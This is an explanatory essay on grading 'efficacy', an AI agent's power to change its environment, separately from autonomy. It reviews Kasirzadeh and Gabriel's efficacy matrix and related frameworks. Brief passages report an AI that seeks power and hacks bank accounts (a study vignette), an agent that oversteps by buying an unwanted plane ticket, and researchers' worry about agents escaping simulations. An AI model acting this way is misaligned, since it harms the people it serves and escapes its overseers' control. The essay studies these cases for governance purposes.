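# Efficacy as a separate dimension in describing AI agents

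## What efficacy means for an AI agent

Efficacy is an AI agent's capacity to perceive its environment and cause changes in it. For example, one financial assistant might recommend trades to an investor, who decides whether to follow the advice, while another places orders on the market itself, for sums that may run into millions of dollars. Both could use the same AI model and produce the same analysis of the same shares, but only the second can lose the investor's money before anyone has read its output.

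*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses this contrast to argue for grading efficacy separately. It adds a medical example in which one system suggests diagnoses to a physician and another administers treatment through connected devices. The paper describes an agent by four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel posted the preprint in April 2025, and *Nature* published a version of it in August 2026.

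An AI agent can have a good deal of efficacy and use it badly. In medicine, by contrast, a drug has efficacy when it produces the result that doctors want. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an agent that was asked to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington and reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. The agent failed, but it still changed something at the library. Competence does count for something in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account, because efficacy depends partly on how much control an agent has over outcomes. It also depends on how consequential the agent's environment is for human life and well-being.

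### From model to agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions in an environment with limited step-by-step human direction. Most recent agents contain a large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. To place an order or send an email, the model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. As Toner and colleagues describe it, the scaffold writes prompts for the model, such as an instruction to operate a web browser, and converts the model's replies into a form that outside systems accept. The results go back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or gets stuck.

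A tool is a function that the agent can call in this way. For the trading assistants, it might be a feed of share prices or a link to a broker that accepts orders. An affordance is any opportunity for action that a deployment gives an agent, so affordances include permissions and network connections as well as tools. Two copies of the executing trader may have the same tool, a link to the same broker, but different affordances because one is authorized to spend $1,000 a day and the other has no limit.

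Turning the recommending trader into the executing one may therefore require no change to the model. An engineer adds the broker link to the scaffold, and the investor signs an authorization. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude more generally that agents with the same underlying model can differ greatly, depending on their environment and the tools and affordances developers add.

Leon Staufer, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, says in Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026) that behaviour relevant to safety comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies, and not just from the model. Of the 30 agents he and his colleagues examined for their AI Agent Index, 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no information about third-party testing. The large AI laboratories publish safety information with each new model, but readers learn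 little from it about products that other companies build on that model.

### Neighbouring properties

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without outside direction or control. A trading agent has little autonomy if it is told to buy 100 shares of a named company at noon, and much more if it is told to manage a portfolio for a month and keep risk low.

Goal complexity is the number of subgoals, steps and trade-offs in the goals an agent can pursue. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast turning off a light switch with selecting the correct interest rate for a national economy. Generality is the range of tasks and domains in which an agent works well. AlphaGo has almost none because it only plays the board game Go.

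Model capability is what the underlying model can do when well prompted and equipped, regardless of what access a product gives it. A model that can write working code to break into a computer still has that capability when it is deployed in a chat window on a cooking website.

The two traders do not isolate efficacy perfectly, because an investor who must approve every trade also limits the assistant's autonomy. A cleaner comparison is to run the executing trader, with the same instructions and the same freedom, first on a practice exchange with imaginary money and then on a real one. Its autonomy, goals, range of tasks and model stay the same, and only what its orders can change is different.

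### Older definitions of an agent

Computer scientists made action on an environment part of the definition of an agent long before language models could use tools. In their 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave a definition that covers anything one can regard as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors to act on them. Franklin and Graesser (1996) argued in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that this definition is too broad, because every program is an agent if taking in input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting.

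Their own definition requires a system that is part of an environment, and that senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. The system's actions must also affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because its output normally doesn't affect what it reads next, and because it runs once and stops. A thermostat qualifies because the heating it switches on raises the temperature it senses. A bacterium also qualifies. Agency also depends on the surroundings, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a place without light.

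The recommending trader is hard to classify under Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. They say of their examples that no other entity has to interpret or use an agent's output, and the recommending trader depends on an investor to do that. But their formal definition doesn't include this condition. The trader might qualify under the formal wording, because an investor who follows its advice changes the portfolio it reads the next day. Both readings give only a yes-or-no answer about whether the trader is an agent.

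Wooldridge came closer to the idea of efficacy in *Intelligent Agents*, a 1999 textbook chapter. He defined an agent as a computer system capable of autonomous action in an environment to meet its design objectives. He called the set of actions available to an agent its "effectoric capability", meaning its ability to modify its environment. In most reasonably complex environments, an agent has partial control at best. Actions also have preconditions. An agent cannot lift a table that is too heavy for it, and it cannot buy a Ferrari without the money, a case similar to that of the trader with a spending limit.

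Wooldridge's definition sets no degrees of effectoric capability, though. When he moves from the thermostat to fly-by-wire aircraft and nuclear reactor control systems, he distinguishes them by their richer decision structures. He borrows Russell and Norvig's classification of environments by whether they are accessible, deterministic, episodic, static and discrete. Those categories reflect how hard the designer's job is. They separate taxi driving from chess because driving is continuous, not because a taxi can injure someone.

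Franklin and Graesser wanted to tell agents from ordinary programs, and Wooldridge wanted to explain how to build agents. Franklin and Graesser did mention in passing that one could classify agents by "the range and effectiveness of their actions", but they then tried classifying software agents by control structures instead. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of a more recent online AI textbook, also uses a thermostat as an example of an agent that senses the world and acts on it.

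Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions from 1995 to 2024 and find efficacy in all of them. The wording of most of the definitions clearly supports this. But for an account of "generative agents" that simulate human behaviour, they cite a phrase about planning the next day, which is weak evidence that the definition requires agents to have causal effects. The definitions of Russell and Norvig, Franklin and Graesser, and Wooldridge all require action on an environment, but none provides a way to express that a reactor controller can change more than a thermostat can.

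### What a single scale hides

Ranking systems from less to more agentic allows for degrees, which a yes-or-no label does not, but systems can be more agentic in different ways. Toner and colleagues rank a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II above one that plays several Atari games, and both above a simple chess engine, mainly because the goals and game environments become more complex. All three play in environments separate from the real world. Toner and colleagues rate a personal assistant that can order food or book a flight as moderately agentic because it has a relatively high capacity for direct action but only moderate goal complexity and independence in planning.

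Toner and colleagues treat these characteristics separately. A single ranking that combined them could easily place the StarCraft player above the assistant. A regulator who then set a threshold between the two would cover the game program but not the assistant, even though the assistant can spend a person's money.

Composite scores have the same weakness. The overall index in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) is a weighted geometric mean of ten scores, including autonomy, planning, embodiment and economic throughput. Suppose two agents differ only in their planning and embodiment scores, which carry equal weight. One scores 8 for planning and 2 for embodiment, and the other scores 2 and 8. The geometric mean of either pair is √(8 × 2) = 4, so both agents get the same index. Yet the first could be a chatbot that plans well, and the second a warehouse robot that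 plans poorly. The paper partly guards against this by setting thresholds on the separate axes for each of its levels.

Separate scores also help a firm that runs an agent, because different properties call for different remedies. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately, separately from its capability and the environment in which it operates. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A firm that worried about its executing trader could move the investor from observer to approver. It could also leave the trader's autonomy unchanged and put less money in the account. The firm could not tell from a single total score which change would help more.

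An account of agency can reject the single scale and still leave out efficacy. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper, agree that the higher levels of agency are hard to place on one scale, and they picture each agent as a point in a space of many dimensions. They start with seven: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. The list omits how much the agent can change, although they describe the AI agents of current interest as able to take actions that change the world. The trader would have the same profile on these seven dimensions on the practice exchange as on the real one, so a regulator would need another dimension to tell the two cases apart.

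### Approaches to grading efficacy

Two distinctions matter when grading efficacy. Potential impact is the changes an agent could cause with the access it has, and realized impact is the changes it has caused. An agent that can trade from a full account but has not yet done so has high potential impact and no realized impact. Mediated impact happens only through a human who interprets, decides or acts on the agent's output, such as an investor who follows its recommendation, while direct impact needs no such person.

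Researchers account for an agent's power to change things in different ways. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give efficacy a separate score, based on a table that combines the agent's degree of control with the type of environment. The recommending trader still has some efficacy under this approach, because its advice can reach the market through the investor. Others treat impact as part of agency or autonomy. Toner and colleagues count direct action among the things that make a system more agentic, so in their account the recommending trader is less of an agent.

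One can also rate the permissions and tools that a deployment grants. This rating would record that the recommending trader can read an account but cannot trade in it. People who put model capability first start instead with what the model could do if well equipped. They would give both traders the same initial assessment, because the two share a model and a developer can add the broker link later.

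Formal measurement draws on information theory and reinforcement learning, and aims to calculate what the other approaches leave to judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest one candidate measure, empowerment, which is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its own later observations. The recommending trader would score above zero only if its advice could affect what it later observes, such as the investor's replies or the portfolio.

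## The case for a separate efficacy score

Grading efficacy separately helps regulators match safeguards to the harm an agent could do. A rule that applies to a model regardless of the product it is used in will burden some harmless products and leave some dangerous ones with too few safeguards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to avoid both errors, and a rule based on autonomy alone would not avoid them. They write that full autonomy is not a desirable goal for an AI system unless its efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are robustly aligned and significantly limited. To apply that condition, a regulator has to know how much the system can change its environment, which can't be determined from its autonomy level.

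Each of the four properties has its own use in their scheme. Autonomy indicates how closely people need to monitor an agent. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is doing what people want, and generality helps determine whether rules for a single sector are enough. Efficacy helps determine the level of risk. They call efficacy a "loose proxy" for an agent's causal power in the domains that matter to people.

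### Control and environment

Efficacy combines an agent's control over its environment with the importance of that environment. An agent with great control over something trivial may therefore have no more efficacy than an agent with slight control over something important.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe four levels of causal impact within an environment:

- *Observation only.* The agent can perceive its environment but cannot change it.
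- *Minor impact.* The agent has few actions available, or its actions have little effect. The effects are typically local and temporary, and they touch only specific parameters of a tightly constrained domain. In the matrix this level has the name "constrained".
- *Intermediate impact.* The agent can make substantial and lasting changes across several parameters or systems, and sometimes creates a new equilibrium that would not have come about naturally.
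- *Comprehensive impact.* The agent can reshape its environment across multiple dimensions and comes close to full control of it.

In an office building, for example, an agent that only reads the temperature sensors is at the observation level. An agent that can also adjust the heating in one meeting room has minor impact on the building. An agent that runs the heating, ventilation and lighting on every floor has at least intermediate impact.

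The environments come in three types. A simulated environment is a strictly defined space with controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment the agent can influence the outside world, but only through people who interpret its output, decide what to do about it or carry it out. In a physical environment the agent handles tangible objects without a human in between, and some of the changes it makes may be irreversible. (There is no type for direct digital action, such as the orders that the executing trader sends to an exchange.)

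On this account, environments differ in whether their states persist, whether anyone can reverse what happens in them, and what the consequences are for other actors. But persistence also helps define the levels of impact, since minor effects are temporary and intermediate ones last. An assessor could therefore lower an agent's score twice for the same fact. For example, if engineers reset a simulation every night, it is the least consequential type of environment, and nothing the agent does there lasts long enough to count clearly as intermediate impact.

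### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the two components in a table that gives each agent a level from E.0 to E.5.

| Type of environment | Observation only | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

The levels represent potential impact and the risk that comes with it. Systems at E.5 have comprehensive control of a physical environment, such as fully autonomous humanoid robots and controllers of critical infrastructure. Observation-only systems get E.0 in every environment because they have no direct causal influence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also hold that an entity unable to influence an environment is not an agent, so strictly speaking, an E.0 system is not an agent.

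They do not state a formula, but every cell follows a simple one. Let constrained control count as 1, intermediate as 2 and comprehensive as 3. Let a simulated environment count as 0, a mediated one as 1 and a physical one as 2. Then:

efficacy level = control + environment, if the agent has any control

efficacy level = 0, if it can only observe

An agent with intermediate control in a physical environment gets 2 + 2 = 4, which is E.4 in the table. Observers need a separate line because addition alone would give a passive sensor in a physical environment 0 + 2 = 2, the same level as an agent that exerts constrained influence through people.

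### What adding the ranks assumes

Three quite different kinds of agent receive E.3: an agent with constrained control in a physical environment (1 + 2), one with intermediate control in a mediated environment (2 + 1), and one with comprehensive control of a simulation (3 + 0). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the tie between the first two shows how the environment can "amplify even limited capabilities".

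Amplifying is more like multiplying than adding. Multiplying the two components' ranks, each from 1 to 3, gives the constrained physical agent 1 × 3 = 3, the intermediate mediated agent 2 × 2 = 4, and the comprehensive simulated agent 3 × 1 = 3. This breaks the three-way tie but preserves the rest of the order, because the two cells at E.2 both become 2 and the two at E.4 both become 6. The switch would still matter to a regulator who wanted to draw a line in the middle of the scale, because only multiplication would allow the line to separate the mediated agent from the other two.

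Neither rule follows from the definitions, because the definitions only put the levels in order. Such ranks are ordinal, like the finishing places in a race, which don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. Adding ordinal ranks requires an assumption about the gaps between them. The matrix is right only if the step from constrained to intermediate control matters as much as the step from a simulated to a mediated environment, and likewise for the other steps.

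Adding the ranks makes sense if each step up in control multiplies the amount an agent can change by ten, and each step up in environment multiplies the importance of a given change by ten. The agent's impact is then proportional to 10^control × 10^environment, which equals 10^(control + environment), so the sum of the ranks puts agents in the correct order. An agent with no control has no impact in any environment, which justifies the zeros for observers.

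If each step in environment instead multiplied importance by a hundred, the exponent would be control + 2 × environment, and the three agents that shared E.3 would get 5 (constrained physical), 4 (intermediate mediated) and 3 (comprehensive simulated). The preprint offers no evidence about the size of the steps, so it gives no reason to prefer a factor of ten to a factor of a hundred.

Much of the matrix doesn't depend on this choice. Its nine cells above E.0 form 36 pairs. In 27 of them, one cell is at least as high as the other on both components and higher on at least one, so any reasonable rule would rank them the same way. In the other nine pairs, one cell has more control and the other has a more consequential environment. The matrix gives both cells the same score in five of these pairs and different scores in the other four.

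At least one of those four rankings is hard to accept. It places an agent with comprehensive control of a simulation (E.3) above an agent with constrained influence through people (E.2). A program that can rebuild every street in a simulated city would therefore have more efficacy than a chatbot whose advice leads a few patients to stop taking their medicine. Yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that agents confined to simulations may need only basic controls, because the harm they could do generally stays inside the simulation. They add that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents escaping. That worry is a reason to watch a very capable agent in a simulation, but control over simulated streets is poor evidence of what an agent could do in the world outside.

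They already reply to objections of this sort in the preprint. The scores apply only "ex ante and in the manner of heuristics", and a more precise picture requires analysing the specific system and the sector that uses it. They accept that the relative weights of the three environments may need adjusting for particular uses. They also suggest that speed of action, scale of impact and thresholds of reversibility could improve the matrix, and they want industry practitioners, safety researchers and governance bodies to help refine it.

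This is a fair defence of the matrix as a first screening tool, where an error of one level does little harm. It would not be enough for a law that imposed heavy duties at E.4 and none at E.3.

Some of the suggested additions also look necessary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that building agents into services with hundreds of millions of users causes "dramatic spikes in efficacy", but the matrix has no entry for the number of users. A tutoring chatbot works through people whether it is used in one classroom or in every school in a country, and its effect on each pupil may be equally small in both cases. An assessor could record the difference in scale only by treating it as a difference in control.

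Speed matters as well. *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese press report by 凤凰网 on the *Nature* version, describes a highly autonomous agent that controls an electricity grid and misjudges a voltage fluctuation. The agent may reroute power wrongly several times before its supervisor has understood the first alarm. The report uses this example to illustrate the dangers of autonomy, but a slower controller with the same powers would leave the supervisor time to step in. Both controllers would be in the same cell of the efficacy matrix.

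### Four systems and their scores

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw up agentic profiles for four systems, scoring each on four properties from 0 to 5. The systems, which are now historical examples, are the Go program AlphaGo, the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 without any tools, the chat-based language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as control of a web browser, and Waymo's self-driving car.

| Property | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
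|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2 because it can influence what people think and decide but cannot act online or in the physical world without them. Among the mediated cells, only constrained control has that score. The preprint's text confusingly calls E.2 an intermediate level of efficacy, even though it does not correspond to intermediate control here.

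Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools an efficacy score of E.3. It works mainly through people, but it can also affect the world more directly through computer operations, such as requests to other programs. The score could equally mean intermediate control in a mediated environment or constrained control in a physical one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't say which combination they meant, and a reader who sees only "E.3" can't tell, or rule out a system with complete control inside a simulation.

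Waymo's car gets E.4, which in a physical environment means intermediate control. It carries passengers among other vehicles, and its actions can be only partly reversed, if at all. Its effects are significant but confined to transport.

The table gives some support for scoring efficacy separately. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both have autonomy level A.3, meaning they perform most tasks independently but rely on people for critical decisions, yet their efficacy differs by two levels. Waymo's car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both have goal complexity GC.4, for agents that balance and sequence many subgoals, but the car is less general and has higher efficacy. An overall ranking would hide these differences. However, the table covers only four systems, hand-picked for the paper, so it cannot establish how often agents that match on one property differ on another in practice.

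The profiles are less useful for showing what tools add. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but the two products use different models, and the preprint attributes Claude's higher goal complexity to its stronger reasoning. A better test would be to score Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without its tools, which the preprint does not do.

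New tools or a different use can change an agent's profile even when the model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore ask when an agent becomes a different one and when its profile needs revising. They compare this to an existing problem in software and model licensing. They don't propose a threshold, but they see a case for regularly reappraising agents in each deployment.

### Where AlphaGo's environment ends

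AlphaGo's efficacy score is the hardest of the four to explain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that AlphaGo has "complete mastery" within its domain, which is simulated. Comprehensive control of a simulated environment scores E.3, but they give AlphaGo E.1, the score for constrained control.

Their reasons are that AlphaGo works only inside a contained game, is further constrained by the rules, can affect only the outcomes of games, and cannot modify the fundamental rules or structure of its environment.

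Whether these reasons justify E.1 depends on what counts as the environment. If it is the board position and the game's result, AlphaGo has a great deal of control. It doesn't choose its opponent's moves, but a player with complete mastery can usually win, so E.3 would be a natural score. If the environment also includes the rules and the software that runs the game, AlphaGo can change only a small part of it, and E.1 seems right.

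The boundary of AlphaGo's environment could be drawn even wider, to include the people who study its games. The environment would then be mediated, and even a minor influence on those people would make AlphaGo E.2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give some reason to take this option seriously when they say, in their discussion of goal complexity, that superhuman performance at games can lead to a series of opportunities and risks for both users and non-users.

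The inability to change the rules can't be the deciding factor. A Waymo car gets E.4 even though it cannot change traffic law, and critical infrastructure controllers are among the examples of E.5 even though a power grid's controller cannot change the laws of physics. If an agent needed power over the rules to have more than minor impact, no agent in a physical environment could score above E.3.

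A better defence of E.1 relies on the definition of minor impact, which covers agents that affect only specific parameters within tightly constrained domains. The outcome of a Go game fits that description. But this defence lowers an agent's score for control because its environment is narrow. Simulated environments are by definition strictly bounded, so most agents in them would be rated at the constrained level, and it is hard to say what would count as comprehensive control of a simulation.

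Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce efficacy as the level of control an agent can exercise over outcomes, but their four levels mostly describe how large, lasting and widespread the changes are. AlphaGo has far more control over outcomes than a program that plays random legal moves, although both cause the same amount of change, because they place stones on a board and affect nothing else. AlphaGo's score of E.1 therefore makes more sense as a measure of the amount of change. As a measure of control over outcomes, it would be far too low.

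The choice of boundary also matters for agents in the physical world. An agent might run the heating, water, light and ventilation of a single greenhouse. If its environment is the greenhouse, it has nearly full control of a physical environment and scores E.5, the same as the controller of a national power grid. If its environment is the town around the greenhouse, the same agent has constrained control and scores E.3.

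A narrow boundary ought to lower the second component, because a greenhouse matters less to human life than a town does. The matrix doesn't reflect this, because it classifies environments only as simulated, mediated or physical, not by size or by how many people depend on them. An efficacy score is therefore hard to interpret unless the assessor states where the environment ends, and two scores are comparable only if the assessors drew the boundaries the same way. Otherwise, a company that wanted a low score could describe its agent's environment as the whole economy, in which almost any single agent has minor impact.

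### The *Nature* version

All of these levels and scores come from the preprint. For the *Nature* version, the available sources are its abstract and the press report. The abstract, which appears on The Living Library, a website that collects work on innovation in governance, lists the same four dimensions and mentions proposed gradations for each without giving them. It also makes a slightly stronger claim than the preprint's abstract, which offered developers, policymakers and the public an "opportunity to develop governance approaches". The published abstract says that agentic profiles give them guidance for effective AI governance.

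凤凰网 describes the *Nature* piece as an opinion article that profiles the same four systems, but its account of the matrix does not match the preprint. It says that an agent with intermediate control in a physical environment, such as a self-driving car, may have an efficacy level comparable to that of an agent with high control in a simulated one. In the preprint, the first is E.4 and the second is E.3. Either the matrix changed before publication or 凤凰网 paraphrased it loosely, and the abstract is too short to show which.

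The definition of an agent may also have changed. The preprint describes agents as acting "across multiple domains", which fits AlphaGo poorly because its only domain is Go. According to 凤凰网, the definition covers action in one or more domains.

The same report says that the framework is still conceptual and has no quantitative measures ready for use. Researchers still need to quantify efficacy, for which the authors propose using empowerment, and to test whether each scale has the right number of levels. It is also undecided who should design the profiles and who should set the boundaries between levels.

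### How later papers have used the framework

Other researchers have used the four dimensions, but mostly without the E-levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on the preprint and two other frameworks to decide which products count as agents. A product must meet four criteria: autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. For autonomy, the minimum is the intermediate level, A.3, in the preprint's wording. Environmental interaction replaces efficacy and has no levels. A product meets this criterion if it can write to a computer and choose its own tools.

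That test is easy to apply to a product and avoids the arithmetic of the matrix. But it omits half of what efficacy was supposed to capture, because an agent passes whether it can edit files in an empty test folder or prescriptions at a hospital. The test for goal complexity is similarly practical, requiring an agent to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. Staufer and colleagues have separate criteria for impact, but these concern the prominence of a product or its developer. For example, a product qualifies if its developer is worth at least $1 billion.

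*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses the four dimensions to define agents built on language models. It restates efficacy as the ability to interact directly with an environment, and associates it with access to external tools and "the ability to remove humans from the loop". This is narrower than the original definition. ChatGPT-3.5 has no direct access to anything outside the conversation, so it would have little or no efficacy under this wording, whereas the matrix gives it E.2. Removing humans from the loop also sounds more like autonomy. Rystrøm and colleagues then examine 1,304 papers on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for evaluating AI systems. They check for features such as realistic tasks, relevance to the public sector, and measures of cost and fairness, but not for how much an agent can change.

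The separation between efficacy and autonomy was more useful to Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They adopted the preprint's definition of an agent and varied only autonomy, stating that they held efficacy, generality and goal complexity constant. Participants in Britain and the United States read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. In one version, the user tells the system to make money by hacking. In another, the user only asks it to make money, and the system chooses to hack. In the last, the system also sets the goal itself because it is seeking power.

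More than 50 participants read each version and rated, from 0 to 100, how far the user and the AI had caused the losses. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI averaged 62.2 and the user 82. When the AI chose the method, it averaged 79.5 and the user 50.9. The ratings hardly changed when the AI also set the goal, averaging 78.1 for the AI and 48 for the user.

Efficacy seems constant across the three stories, since the system breaks into bank accounts in all of them. Goal complexity is less clearly constant, because the preprint's highest level includes generating one's own goals, and the system does that in only one story. Still, the study shows that researchers can hold an agent's effects fixed while changing its freedom, and that people then judge its causal role differently. It doesn't show how people would respond to a difference in efficacy, because no participant read about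 a less powerful system.

Carro and Lagnado came closer to that question by dividing the AI into a language model and an agentic component. Participants judged the agentic component to be more of a cause than the language model.

Citations sometimes overstate the preprint's influence. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) cites it for the point that the word "agent" has no single clear use, then adopts its own definition of an agent as an artificial entity that acts according to an objective function to change the state of its environment. Like Russell and Norvig's definition, this one makes changing the environment essential to being an agent and does not allow for degrees.

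## The case for counting impact as part of agency or autonomy

Several groups of researchers count an agent's effect on the world as part of its agency or autonomy instead of scoring it separately. They argue that a system that runs unsupervised but changes nothing is not autonomous in a sense that matters for harm. For example, a program that plays chess against itself can run without supervision, but supervising it would not make anyone safer.

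### Directness of impact

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, build this idea into their account of agency. They list four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- *Underspecification.* The system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
- *Directness of impact.* The system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
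- *Goal-directedness.* The system acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning.* The system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

They compare two ways of compiling a literature review. Someone with a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and writes down what is relevant. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching itself.

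Directness describes how an effect reaches the world, not its size. A program that deletes one duplicate file and a program that cuts off a city's electricity are equally direct if no human steps in. A trading agent that executes trades is more direct than one that recommends them, but its directness is the same whether its account holds $100 or $10 million.

Chan and colleagues seem to require more than directness for agency when they discuss factory robots. They describe many of these robots as highly autonomous but lacking agency, because the robots work strictly within a factory and affect only the product they are making. Yet a welding robot's impact is very direct, since it acts on metal with no human in between. Their reason for denying it agency is that its effects are narrow, which none of the four characteristics measures. One could also deny it agency because it follows detailed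 instructions and is therefore low on underspecification, but they don't give that reason.

The same gap applies to some of the harms that concern them most. They warn that many small decisions can add up to lasting damage, and cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped raise housing costs across the United States. An assessor who recorded only how directly such an algorithm acts would miss how many tenants it affects.

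*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a later paper led by Chan, assigns relatively low agency to systems that only aid human decisions or that produce outputs without acting in the world, such as image classifiers. It counts online platforms as part of the real world, so placing an order on a stock exchange is an action in the world. The efficacy matrix has no category for such an order.

### Difficult environments and consequential ones

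*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments while adapting and needing little direct supervision. Its four components are goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution.

Environmental complexity comes closest to efficacy, but it measures how difficult an environment is. An environment is more complex if it spans several domains, involves many stakeholders, or requires a system to operate for long periods or use several external tools. In the paper's example, a system that plays any board game expertly has greater environmental complexity than one that plays only chess, though neither can change anything beyond the games.

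An environment's difficulty can differ widely from its stakes. Sending $10 million through a bank's website may take one short form and one click, while winning an unfamiliar board game may take great skill but matter to nobody.

Shavit and colleagues treat stakes as a property of particular actions. They recommend that users approve decisions such as large, irreversible financial transactions, and suggest that companies prioritize testing high-risk actions. In one of their examples, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The user's loss depends on the fare and the airline's refund policy, neither of which affects how agentic the system is.

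"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" calls agenticness an "impact multiplier", meaning that AI's effects on society will probably be more frequent and more pronounced as systems become more agentic. This claim is about the whole field of AI. If it also holds for individual systems, an assessor needs to know what agenticness is multiplying, and the paper's four components of agenticness don't describe that.

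An older framework for robots also grades difficulty. The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), from a working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates machines such as drones and driverless ground vehicles on three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from humans. To explain why it used three axes, the group gave the example of a washing machine, which needs no human during a wash cycle, though that alone does not make it highly autonomous.

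One of the group's proposed measures of environmental complexity is a "solution ratio":

environmental complexity = possible choices ÷ correct choices

In the middle of a flat, empty field, every direction a vehicle can move in is acceptable, so the ratio of possible moves to acceptable ones is 1. If only 5 of 20 possible moves are acceptable, the ratio is 4. If none is acceptable, the environment is infinitely complex. The group also proposed grading how hard each solution is to carry out, because a bridge barely wider than the vehicle is harder to cross than a broad one.

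The ratio is the same whether the vehicle crossing the field is carrying blankets or explosives. The framework includes risk elsewhere, as one of many factors that make a mission complex, along with time limits and the need for precision. A dangerous mission and a safe but intricate one could therefore receive the same score.

A high ALFUS score is also meant to indicate lower risk, because NIST's group expected risk to grow with the gap between the capability a mission requires and the capability the machine has. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by contrast, associate higher efficacy with higher risk. Both can be right, because a more capable drone is less likely to crash on a given flight, but a drone with more power over its surroundings can do more damage if something goes wrong. If one number combined capability with power over surroundings, a regulator could not tell whether a system with a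 higher score needed more supervision or less.

The group allowed for a single index that averages the three axes, but thought it would probably be oversimplified. It also said people could use each axis independently.

### Scoring autonomy from code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) make impact half of their measure of autonomy in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*. They focus on "decision autonomy", an AI system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight. After reviewing regulations, standards in other industries and earlier AI research, they conclude that degrees of autonomy depend on possible impact and oversight.

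Their review better supports the half about oversight. The EU AI Act's definition, as they quote it, mentions only independence from human involvement. The standard levels for self-driving cars depend partly on how restricted the driving environment is, and earlier US guidance on unmanned systems refers to the difficulty of the environment. None of them grades how bad an action's consequences could be.

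They assess an agent by reading its orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that passes messages between the model, its tools and the user. This doesn't require running the agent, so the assessment costs little and the agent can't do any damage during it. They developed the method for AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents with language models.

They score five attributes. The environment scale refers to Docker, a tool that runs a program inside a container so that the program cannot directly alter the host computer.

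| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Pre-configured tools for specific actions | Can run code, which permits arbitrary actions |
| Impact: environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Docker container protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Oversight: orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions between agents | Flexible but finite interactions | Interactions with no set end |
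| Oversight: human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Oversight: observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Raters can determine most of these levels from an application's settings. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input has three values: "always", "terminate" and "never". An application gets the higher level for actions unless its code switches off code execution, and the higher level for environment if the code switches off Docker. For orchestration, raters look for a cap on the number of rounds or automatic replies. Observability takes more judgement, because raters must search for code that records the agent's activity or displays it to users.

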